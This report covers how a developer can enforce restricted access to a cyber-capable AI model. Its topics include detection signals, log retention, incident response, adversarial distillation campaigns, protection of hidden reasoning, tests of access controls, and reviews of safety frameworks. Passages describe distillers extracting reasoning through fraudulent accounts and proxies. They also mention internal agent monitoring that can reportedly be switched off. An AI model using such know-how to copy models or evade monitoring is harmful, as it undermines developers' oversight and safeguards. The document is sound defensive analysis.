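| New device or place | A computer or network the user has never used before | A replacement laptop, or travel | Ask for the hardware key again |
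| Use outside assigned work | A contractor hired to rate essays asks for exploits | A new assignment that nobody recorded | Ask the vendor's manager the same day |
| Several people on one account | Sessions in two cities at once, or requests around the clock | An AI agent working alongside its user | Pause the second session |
| Requests for unlisted models | Refusals for models the user may not use | A typing mistake, or an outdated program | Refuse, and alert a person if it happens again |
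| Sudden rise in volume | Many times the user's normal number of requests | A scan of a large program | Slow the account down |

False alarms are the main difficulty. At an invented leak rate of 0.1 percent per user a year, the developer with 2,500 users has 2.5 leaks a year. If 1 percent of users appear on a new device or in a new place each day, the developer gets 25 alarms a day, or 9,125 a year. Even if every leak sets one off, only about one alarm in 3,650 is real, and anyone who had to investigate them all would soon stop looking carefully. It is better for the server to respond automatically by asking the user to touch their hardware key, which an honest user can do but a thief with a copied session token cannot.

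People should focus on combinations of signs. If 1 percent of users show a second sign each day, such as asking for unusual work, and the two signs are independent, both will appear together about 91 times a year, which a small team can investigate properly. The team would miss an intruder who shows only one sign, so the automatic responses have to stay in place.

A person should review a request for an unlisted model sooner than the other signs, because approved users seldom have a reason to make such a request. A program can also check whether contractors stay within their assignments, if the vendor supplies the assignments in a machine-readable form.

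Location is a less reliable sign of unauthorised use than it seems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes thousands of fraudulent accounts that sent their traffic through residential proxies, which relay it over ordinary home internet connections. Someone with an analyst's stolen credentials could use the same method to make requests appear to come from the analyst's city.

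The developer can also plant decoys, such as an API key that grants no access, where only an intruder would look for one. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the key, so a single attempt justifies alerting staff immediately, even at night. A decoy catches only intruders who find it, but it takes almost no effort to set up and produces very few false alarms.

### Harm that shows only across many requests

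A program that reads every request may still miss an attack if it reads them one at a time. An attacker can ask on Monday what a piece of code does, on Wednesday why it fails on long names, and a week later for a test that makes it fail reliably. A defender might make the same requests. Someone can identify the attacker only by looking at the requests together and noticing, for instance, that the code belongs to a company the user doesn't work for.

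Anthropic found a fraud that no single exchange revealed, because each one looked like ordinary role-play. A studio based in China used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April, these characters sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 real people.

Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to ai.rud.is. These records help it notice when someone uses a customer's stolen key against that customer. But some customers have had zero-retention arrangements, under which Anthropic does not keep their requests, and the change would override that preference.

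There is evidence that people abuse such arrangements. Anthropic investigated a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator regained access within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners.

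Honest customers lose a good deal of privacy when their requests are logged. Those requests may contain a bank's unpublished source code or a hospital's patient details. A cyber model's log also becomes a list of unrepaired flaws, so a thief who stole it could learn of them without using the model. At the pace of Project Glasswing's first six weeks, 30 days of complete logs would hold over 6,000 serious flaws, many of them still unrepaired.

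ai.rud.is expects some highly regulated customers to leave over the change. That would be a real loss if they were hospitals or power companies, since these are the defenders the restriction is meant to help.

Thirty days of logs may also be too few for investigators. Anthropic's threat report describes criminals who used a stolen API key for roughly three weeks. A 30-day log would still include their first request only if the developer noticed the theft within about nine days of their last request. The earliest of the incidents at Irregular happened about three months before anyone found it, so a 30-day log would no longer have included it.

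A reasonable compromise is to keep a usage record, showing who used which model, when and how much, for longer than the text of the requests. The developer could encrypt the text, require two people to open it, and delete it after 30 days unless an investigation needs it. The usage record could be kept for a year, so that an investigator could still establish who had used the model long after the text was deleted. This record contains no source code, but it could still reveal sensitive information, such as a sudden rise in activity by a hospital's security team.

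### Fourteen days against ninety minutes

How long an intruder keeps access depends on how quickly the developer discovers it and then cuts it off. In April, the contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about 14 days. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, so more than 99 percent of the exposure came before the company knew.

The 14-day figure is rounded, but the result hardly depends on it. If the model had been reachable for only a week, the share of the exposure that came before detection would still be 99.1 percent. Instant containment would have shortened the exposure by 90 minutes, whereas an alarm after one day would have cut it from 336 hours to 25.5, or by 92 percent. A developer in this position should spend its next month on detecting intruders sooner, since its response is already fast.

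In one case in Anthropic's threat report, an attacker took roughly three hours to go from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems. A model developer that noticed the first suspicious request and responded within 90 minutes could have interrupted an attack like that halfway through.

Since the notice came from outside, a developer should also make it easy for outsiders to report unauthorised use. It can publish a contact address, pay for useful reports and have someone on call at weekends. But tips are most likely to expose people who talk about what they have done, as the Discord group did.

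### What to do after an alarm

Suppose a tip includes a screenshot of the restricted model and names a data-labelling vendor, but no user.

The developer should first revoke the intruder's access. If it doesn't know which credential the intruder holds, it should suspend all access through the vendor and restore honest users one at a time. It has to cancel a stolen key and all tokens and sessions that came from it, and stop any task still running. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI says its Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job, and that output also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable. OpenAI describes it as a control on its own research models, but a similar switch for each credential would stop an intruder's agent in the middle of a task.

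Investigators sometimes prefer to watch an intruder for a few days to identify them. This is hard to justify with a cyber model, because the intruder might obtain a working exploit every hour.

The developer must then preserve the logs. It should suspend automatic deletion immediately and ask the vendor and the cloud companies to do the same, since with 30-day retention another day of evidence is lost every night. Staff should disable the suspect accounts rather than delete them, because deleting an account may also delete its history.

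Once the records are safe, investigators can find every model the intruder reached. The April key gave access to several, so a search limited to the model in the screenshot would have missed some of the use. Investigators should look for everything done with the credential, then for other credentials that appeared on the same device or network. They also need to read the models' answers to find any exploits they wrote.

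Investigators next check whether anyone reached the weights, since the flaw that exposed the key might have exposed them too. The storage system's records show who opened the weight files. Investigators can also compare how much data left the servers with how much the model wrote. If the servers sent out 40 gigabytes and the recorded answers total 3, the remaining 37 gigabytes were something other than answers.

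The developer should start notifying others once it knows roughly what happened, without waiting for every detail. An early notice may contain mistakes, but the developer can correct them later. It most urgently needs to tell the maintainers of any software for which the intruder obtained an exploit. The vendor needs to know so that it can search its own systems, and a customer whose key was stolen must replace it. In the cases in its threat report, Anthropic also shared information with the authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate.

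After a stolen key is cancelled, the thief can use the same flaw in the vendor's platform to get another. The developer should keep the platform offline until an engineer has repaired the flaw and tried to repeat the theft.

The last step is to search for similar faults elsewhere, such as on other platforms that hold a single key for many models. The Next Web reports that the stolen key was on the same feedback platforms that lacked biological classifiers, and both problems lasted until April. Thoroughly examining those platforms after finding either fault would have had a good chance of revealing the other.

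### Distillation by accounts that look legitimate

Distillation calls for the same response, but it is harder to notice, because every request may come from an account that passed the developer's checks and paid its bills. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), malicious actors can use distillation to copy a model's main abilities without necessarily copying its safety measures. The brief is also meant not to discourage authorised distillation, which developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models.

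Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily produce. Commercial resellers ran many of the accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

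By September, Anthropic had identified further campaigns from seven Chinese companies. The table gives its counts for five of them. The daily averages are simple divisions, and all except Xiaomi's cover only the part of each campaign for which Anthropic gave the number of accounts.

| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak | About 850 at the peak |
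| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | About 6 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given | Unknown |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | About 13 |

A limit of 200 requests a day per user would have hindered Alibaba and Zhipu but not Moonshot or Xiaomi. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. In February it described DeepSeek accounts that shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Distillers also tend to send thousands of variations on one request, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

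These accusations rest mainly on Anthropic's own data, although it says other companies corroborated some of them. Anthropic competes with the companies it names and has used the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, China's Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that such American allegations lacked factual and legal grounds, and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique. Distillation is common, but that doesn't explain the use of thousands of accounts under false names.

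Banning accounts one by one achieves little against such networks. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them all at once. It can also require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. A distiller may react just as fast to a new model. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of a Claude release, so a developer should watch most closely in the first days after a launch.

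eSecurity Planet reports that American agencies advise developers to share intelligence and to change a model's responses when they suspect malicious distillation. Changing responses needs care with a cyber model. If the developer wrongly suspects a hospital and quietly gives it worse answers, the hospital may leave a dangerous flaw unrepaired. If the developer openly refused instead, the hospital's analyst could at least complain.

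A restricted model has an advantage here because nobody can sign up for it with a false name and a stolen card unless the vetting fails. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, though it could count only the attempts it detected. One distiller's behaviour supports the claim that safeguards make a difference. Zhipu first tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, the guarded public model, but gave up after the safeguards degraded its results. It then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, explicitly because it considered their safeguards weaker.

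Vetting sometimes fails. In February, Anthropic listed security research programmes, educational accounts and startup programmes among the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Security researchers are the applicants a cyber access programme is meant to attract. Proxy services also use API keys stolen from real companies, so someone trying to distil the model could get in through an honest partner's account.

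Cyber classifiers alone cannot prevent dangerous abilities from being copied through distillation. Anthropic's research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous cyber or biological abilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects, because it learns general reasoning. The website designs that the Discord group reportedly requested in April would therefore have had some value as training material if anyone had collected enough of them.

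### Protecting the model's reasoning

Distillers especially want a model's intermediate reasoning, which developers usually hide or show only in summary. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, reports how often automated attackers recovered this reasoning in the company's own tests. For reasoning from an earlier request, the average success rate was 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning from the current request, the average rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), which also says that OpenAI used six attacking models.

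Those are large improvements, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests, and human attackers may find methods that its automated attackers missed. Both the model and the safeguards changed, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

A distiller with a low success rate can still collect a lot of material by making enough attempts. If it made a million attempts and succeeded as often as OpenAI's attackers, it would recover 540,000 pieces of reasoning at a 54 percent success rate and 2,000 at 0.2 percent. The lower figure is well below the 10,000 transcripts in Anthropic's definition of a successful attack. But at the peak rate that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a distiller succeeding 0.2 percent of the time would pass 10,000 within two days. The developer therefore has to close the distiller's accounts as well as protect the reasoning.

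OKDiario reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for unauthorised distillation, and that the pace rose markedly in the summer. Once OpenAI confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts and passes indicators to other companies. The weekly figures are for accounts rather than attackers, so a few large networks may make up most of the total.

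OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes one campaign. It traces the earliest activity to the first week of July and attributes a central part of the campaign to people linked to Moonshot, according to OKDiario. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models to obtain the models' reasoning. They did not break OpenAI's encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations, so a check for stolen files would have found nothing.

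OpenAI also studied how much the hidden reasoning helps a distiller. It trained two copies of the same student model on another model's coding and defensive security work. It gave one copy the exact reasoning and the other only what a customer normally sees, including a summary of the reasoning. OKDiario reports that the first copy usually did better after initial training. After further training, it stayed ahead only when both copies could use the largest amount of computing OpenAI tested. With less computing, the copy trained on summaries did better.

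OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit how much cyber ability a distiller can copy. The caution is justified, because the student trained without the reasoning sometimes outperformed the one trained with it. On this evidence, hiding the reasoning is a useful obstacle, but a distiller can still learn a good deal from ordinary answers.

Anthropic's defences have similar limits. ai.rud.is describes two defences that replace text with a shorter version. Anthropic has summarised its models' reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4. For Fable 5, a smaller model also rewrites the main model's remarks between tool uses. Anthropic trained other models on the altered transcripts and found that they gained clearly less skill at coding and cyber tasks, although the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get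 round them.

A distiller may not need to contact the developer. Anthropic says another Chinese company, SenseTime, bought transcripts from intermediaries that had recorded their own customers' conversations with Claude. Each request in Anthropic's logs could have come from an honest person asking an ordinary question. A partner that uses a restricted model through another company's programming tool also risks having its conversations recorded and sold, so the developer should approve the tools its partners use as well as the partners.

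## Testing whether the restriction is enforced

A rule that partners may use only approved tools has no effect unless the server refuses other tools, and the developer won't know whether it does until somebody tries one. The same is true of the programme's underlying promise that only approved partners can use the model. Nobody can test that promise as written, because it doesn't specify who counts as a partner, what counts as use or which systems it covers.

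### Turning a policy into claims

The imaginary developer with 60 partner organisations also has researchers, raters and evaluators in its register of routes, so the sentence is false on the day the developer publishes it. "The model" might also leave out a public version with the same weights. The developer should replace the sentence with narrower claims that a test could prove wrong. The table gives five such claims, with invented owners, dates and limits.

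| Claim | Test | Evidence to keep | Owner | Date run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server refuses everyone who is not on the list | Request the model from valid accounts that lack permission, on every route | Each refusal, the check that caused it, and an approved account's success on the same route | Head of partnerships | 4 May |
| The register lists every endpoint that serves the model | Compare the register with bills, records of copied weights and a network scan | Every unlisted endpoint and what staff did about it | Infrastructure team | 6 May |
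| A cancelled credential stops working everywhere within 15 minutes | Cancel a test user's access without warning and keep sending requests | The time of the last answer on each route | Security team | 11 May |
| Accounts without an exemption always get the blocking classifiers | Send a harmless phrase that the classifiers have to block | The block and its log entry, for each route | Safety team | 12 May |
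| No weight server can send out more than 100 kilobytes a second | Try to send out a large file of random numbers | The highest rate reached and the time of the first alarm | Infrastructure team | 18 May |

The owner is responsible for the result and any repair. Someone from another team should run the test, since people rarely try hard to break their own work.

The accounts that should be refused must be valid, because a made-up key would fail authentication and so wouldn't test authorisation. The tester could use the accounts of an ordinary customer, a rater assigned to another model, a partner's employee who has changed jobs and an evaluator whose contract has ended. Testing these four accounts on six routes with three possible names for the model takes 72 requests, which a program can send every night. An approved account should succeed on each route at the same time. Otherwise the refusals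 might only mean that the server was down.

Testing a random sample of customer accounts can miss a fault that gives thousands of unauthorised users access. Suppose the developer has 5 million ordinary accounts and 1 percent of them, or 50,000, wrongly have access. If the developer tests 300 at random, there is still about a 5 percent chance that all 300 will be refused. The developer should therefore also extract every permission entry for the restricted model and compare the entries with the approved list.

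Comparing two searches for unlisted endpoints can give an estimate of how many both missed. Suppose the developer's bills lead to eight unlisted endpoints and a network scan finds six, including four of those eight. The scan found half of the endpoints known from the bills, so if the searches are independent, it probably found about half of all the unlisted endpoints. That suggests a total of about 12, of which the two searches have found ten. The true number may be higher, because an endpoint on a vendor's premises could be missing from both the developer's bills and its network.

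In the revocation drill, a staff member cancels a test user's access at 10:00. The user's API key stops working at 10:02, but a token that the server doesn't recheck works until 10:41, and one cloud platform answers requests until 11:55. An agent that the user started before 10:00 keeps receiving answers until 13:20. The developer's revocation time is therefore three hours and 20 minutes, not the claimed 15 minutes, because an intruder could be using the route that stays open longest. The developer should run some drills on a Friday evening, when fewer staff are available.

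Sending a blocked phrase tests whether a classifier is running, just as antivirus makers have long used a harmless file to test their products. Sending one through Anthropic's human feedback platforms in May 2025 would have revealed the missing biological classifiers that day instead of eleven months later. The tester also has to check for the log entry, because a classifier can block a request without recording it.

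These tests help to show whether a control is only written in a policy, has been installed and switched on, or actually works. To show that it works, the developer needs a recent test in which the control blocked an attempt on the route in question. A pass goes out of date when the system changes. If an engineer replaces the login system on 5 May, the refusals of 4 May are evidence only about the old system.

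Published descriptions of security often cover only which controls are installed. According to ai.rud.is, the ten weight controls in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* include a rule that only approved programs may run, device checks, limits on where cloud storage may be located and a ban on privileged operations from unapproved places. These measures are sensible, but a list of them doesn't show how often each one has stopped a tester.

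### What published safety frameworks promise

An outsider might look for testable claims in companies' safety frameworks, which explain how the companies will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score ran from 0 percent, when a framework didn't mention a subject, to 100 percent. Phrases such as "we may consider" earned less than firm commitments. One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two others reviewed them all for consistency.

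Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The table shows the criteria most relevant to enforcement. "Security" here means protecting the weights from theft, which Stelling and colleagues call containment.

| What the framework should contain | Scores |
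|---|---|
| A stated security threshold | G42 90%, Google DeepMind and Meta 75%, OpenAI 10% |
| A measurable security threshold | Google DeepMind 50%; ten of the 12 companies 0% |
| A description of the security measures | Amazon 74%, Microsoft 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40%, Meta 10%, xAI and Naver 0% |
| Proof that the measures meet the threshold | Amazon 50%; Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI 25%; the other eight 10% or less |
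| Outside verification of the security measures | Anthropic and OpenAI 25%, the only two with a substantive process |
| A measurable threshold for safeguards against misuse | No company above 10% |

Meta explained what its security should achieve but hardly described how it would achieve it. OpenAI described many of its measures but declined to say how much security would be enough. In both cases, an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company had met its commitment. Google DeepMind scored 50 percent because it referred to RAND's security levels, which give readers something definite to check, although deciding whether a company has reached a given level requires some judgement.

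The criterion for measurable safeguards matters most for a restricted model. OpenAI's framework listed limiting access to vetted users as an aim and scored 75 percent for describing what its safeguards should achieve. But no company gave a figure that its safeguards could fail to meet. Stelling and colleagues suggest, as an example, a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. A similar measure for access might be the number of requests from unapproved accounts that the model answered, which should be zero.

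Stelling and colleagues scored companies from their documents, so a company with good security but a short framework would have scored badly, while detailed promises would have scored well even if the company broke them. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped to write the G42 framework, which got the highest score for a stated threshold. They disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores. They assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026, so it might score differently now.

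### How the February 2026 Risk Report missed a route

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* assessed the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff used, and examined safeguards as well as the models' abilities. For known chemical and biological weapons, it described classifiers that outside bounty hunters and red-teamers had tried to defeat. Anthropic also searched for publicly known ways round the classifiers, manually vetted users who were exempt from them, and had controls against theft of the model weights. It rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

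These measures mostly concerned how well the classifiers worked where they were running. A bounty hunter who spends a month attacking the public service can find a jailbreak, but can't discover that a contractors' platform has no classifiers. Anthropic also vetted only the users it had knowingly exempted, so the vetting didn't cover the contractors, who were exempt by accident.

Anthropic later raised the rating because the report had left out the feedback platforms. A list of routes might have prevented the mistake, though more bounty hunters would not have. If the February report had listed each route and stated whether anyone had seen the classifiers block a request there, its writers would have had to find out about the feedback platforms or leave that entry blank.

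### The dispute over Anthropic's security standard

A claim can also fail because readers disagree about which attackers it covers. In November 2025, the post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* accused Anthropic of falling short of its ASL-3 Security Standard, which its Responsible Scaling Policy then required for the weights of its more dangerous models. In the standard, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it covered included criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. It excluded states that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated" insiders, who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

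In the post, Habryka argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could each form a corporate espionage team. Claude ran in many of their data centres, so copies of the weights were there. If a senior executive approved the theft, the team could reach those machines, alter access records and read the weights from memory. Anthropic had promised to withstand such teams and probably couldn't, so it was probably breaking its policy. Habryka didn't think this was especially reckless. He put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent.

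Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added by email that the policy's 14 May 2025 update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

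Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was outside the policy. He thought "insider" naturally included people at partner companies with authorised access, and cited a US government definition of insider threats. Habryka replied that almost everyone he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's staff, or at most its staff and contractors. He estimated that the wider meaning excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, when readers would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights. But the policy referred to access to the systems that process the weights, and a data centre manager may have that access without permission to see the weights.

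Habryka has the better argument about the wording, because a policy that promises protection from corporate spies but counts a cloud company's executives as insiders needs to make that explicit. Karnofsky has a good argument about the danger, since he was mainly worried about terrorists and small groups, and a cloud company caught stealing from a customer would suffer enormously. He said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

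The exchange could not establish whether the weights were safe, because the public had only a policy and an assurance. A narrower claim would have helped, such as that nobody at a cloud company can read the weights without approval from someone at Anthropic. Anthropic could test this by giving a tester the same access as a data centre technician and seeing whether the tester could copy a dummy weight file placed on the machine. It could also publish how many people at its partners have that kind of access, which Habryka and Karnofsky were guessing at.

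### Who can check from outside

Assurances are more convincing from testers with no stake in the result. Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR among the organisations that have tested its models. A government institute doesn't depend on the developer for its income. But testing what a model can do is different from testing who can access it. An institute might find that a model writes excellent exploits without discovering that a former contractor can still use an old key to access it.

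METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written assessments. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the February report's argument that AI automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR saw some material that the public didn't, and found that the report did not adequately support this claim. In May, METR (2026) published the review together with a second version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that readers use the original. Readers can therefore see what METR thought before Anthropic had a chance to respond.

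That was a real check on Anthropic, but it concerned a different section from the one with the missing classifiers. A reviewer with the full text on biological weapons would probably have missed that gap too, because Anthropic hadn't noticed it and so couldn't have written about it. Finding it required sending a request through the platform or reading the raw transcripts.

An auditor could check enforcement by demanding logs, choosing accounts to test and repeating the company's drills, but auditors have no agreed method. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh for importance, and specifications for the most demanding red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness. Until such standards exist, a firm that reads policies for a week and a firm that tries to steal the model's weights can both call their work a security audit. Three of the paper's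 authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, although RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. Irregular also ran the evaluations in which an open internet connection went unnoticed, so a developer should ask for evidence of an auditor's own security.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months and can test systems as they change. The METR staff member who attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring for three weeks did something close to this. Such an evaluator sees far more than a visiting auditor, but depends on the company for access and may come to like the people being reviewed. A written guarantee of independence would help. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and scored all 12 zero on that criterion.

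Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing the company's board, may request an external review of the August *Risk Report* but had not done so, according to thezvi. The Next Web reports that Anthropic used Mythos 5 to compare a draft with the company's internal documents, messages and code. In 24 minutes, the model produced a review that described the section as candid but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. They were useful, but the review was not an outside check because Anthropic's own model produced it from Anthropic's own records.

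Legislators can't inspect a company's servers, so they have to rely on its answers to their questions. The Office of Rep. Casar observed in its September letter about the incidents at Irregular that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them. A company could address this doubt by planting a harmless incident, such as an unexpected connection out of a sandbox, and timing how long its staff take to find it.

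### What the law requires

Two jurisdictions have given safety frameworks legal weight, according to Stelling and colleagues. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks. Providers can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set risk-management criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to cover models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as one.

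The Californian fine could discourage the precise claims that make enforcement testable, because it is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to cancel stolen credentials within 15 minutes than a promise to take "appropriate" measures. A regulator could reduce this problem by specifying some of the claims itself, so that companies don't take on more legal risk by being precise.

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed stricter duties in its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US government. Large developers would have to run regular penetration tests covering their weights, training systems and insiders, and tell a government agency what kinds of problems they found and whether they had fixed them. They would also have to certify each year that they had followed their own frameworks, and face penalties for material misrepresentation. At least one evaluator with no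 financial interest in the company would see the full risk report and publish a review. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random.

These are one company's proposals, and they leave a gap for restricted models. Developers would have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which includes theft of the weights but covers unauthorised use of a running model only if serious harm follows. The contractors' two-week use of Mythos Preview would probably not have qualified. A legislature that wanted to know whether restrictions hold could expand the definition to include any use of a restricted model by someone not on the approved list.

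### How much evidence to publish

Evidence that would reassure the public can also help an intruder. Anthropic's August report says that its internal monitoring doesn't cover all use of AI agents and that there are simple ways to switch it off. The public version leaves out the details, partly to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models, according to ai.rud.is. Leaving them out seems right, since details of an unrepaired weakness would show people how to avoid the monitor.

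The report's treatment of its ten weight controls is harder to defend. Anthropic didn't say which six have redacted caveats, so readers have to doubt the other four as well. In its June proposals, the company said developers should redact only what is necessary and note the nature of each redaction. It could have marked the six controls and still kept the caveats secret, although that would have given an intruder a hint about where to look.

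Outside reviewers can read text that companies redact from their public reports. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic said that it redacts text that would make misuse easier or reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit, and that it asks reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on an unredacted text and found that the evidence was generally represented clearly, though more analysis would help in some places. Readers still have to trust METR, but that is easier than trusting a company to judge its own redactions.

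A company can also publish a less detailed account of its test results. Mythos 5's review objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about the model's behaviour instead of describing it in general terms. The imaginary developer might likewise report that in May, three of its 72 requests from unapproved accounts received an answer, that it fixed the cause within two days and that a repeat test found no more. This would tell an attacker almost nothing that still works. The developer should withhold the addresses it tested, its alarm thresholds and any flaw it has not yet fixed.

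On the day of the test, the developer could also publish a hash of the full record. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from a file, but it reveals nothing useful about the contents of a long file. Even a small change to the file produces a different hash. Once the developer has repaired the flaws, it can release the record, and anyone can compute the hash again to check that the record has not changed since the test.
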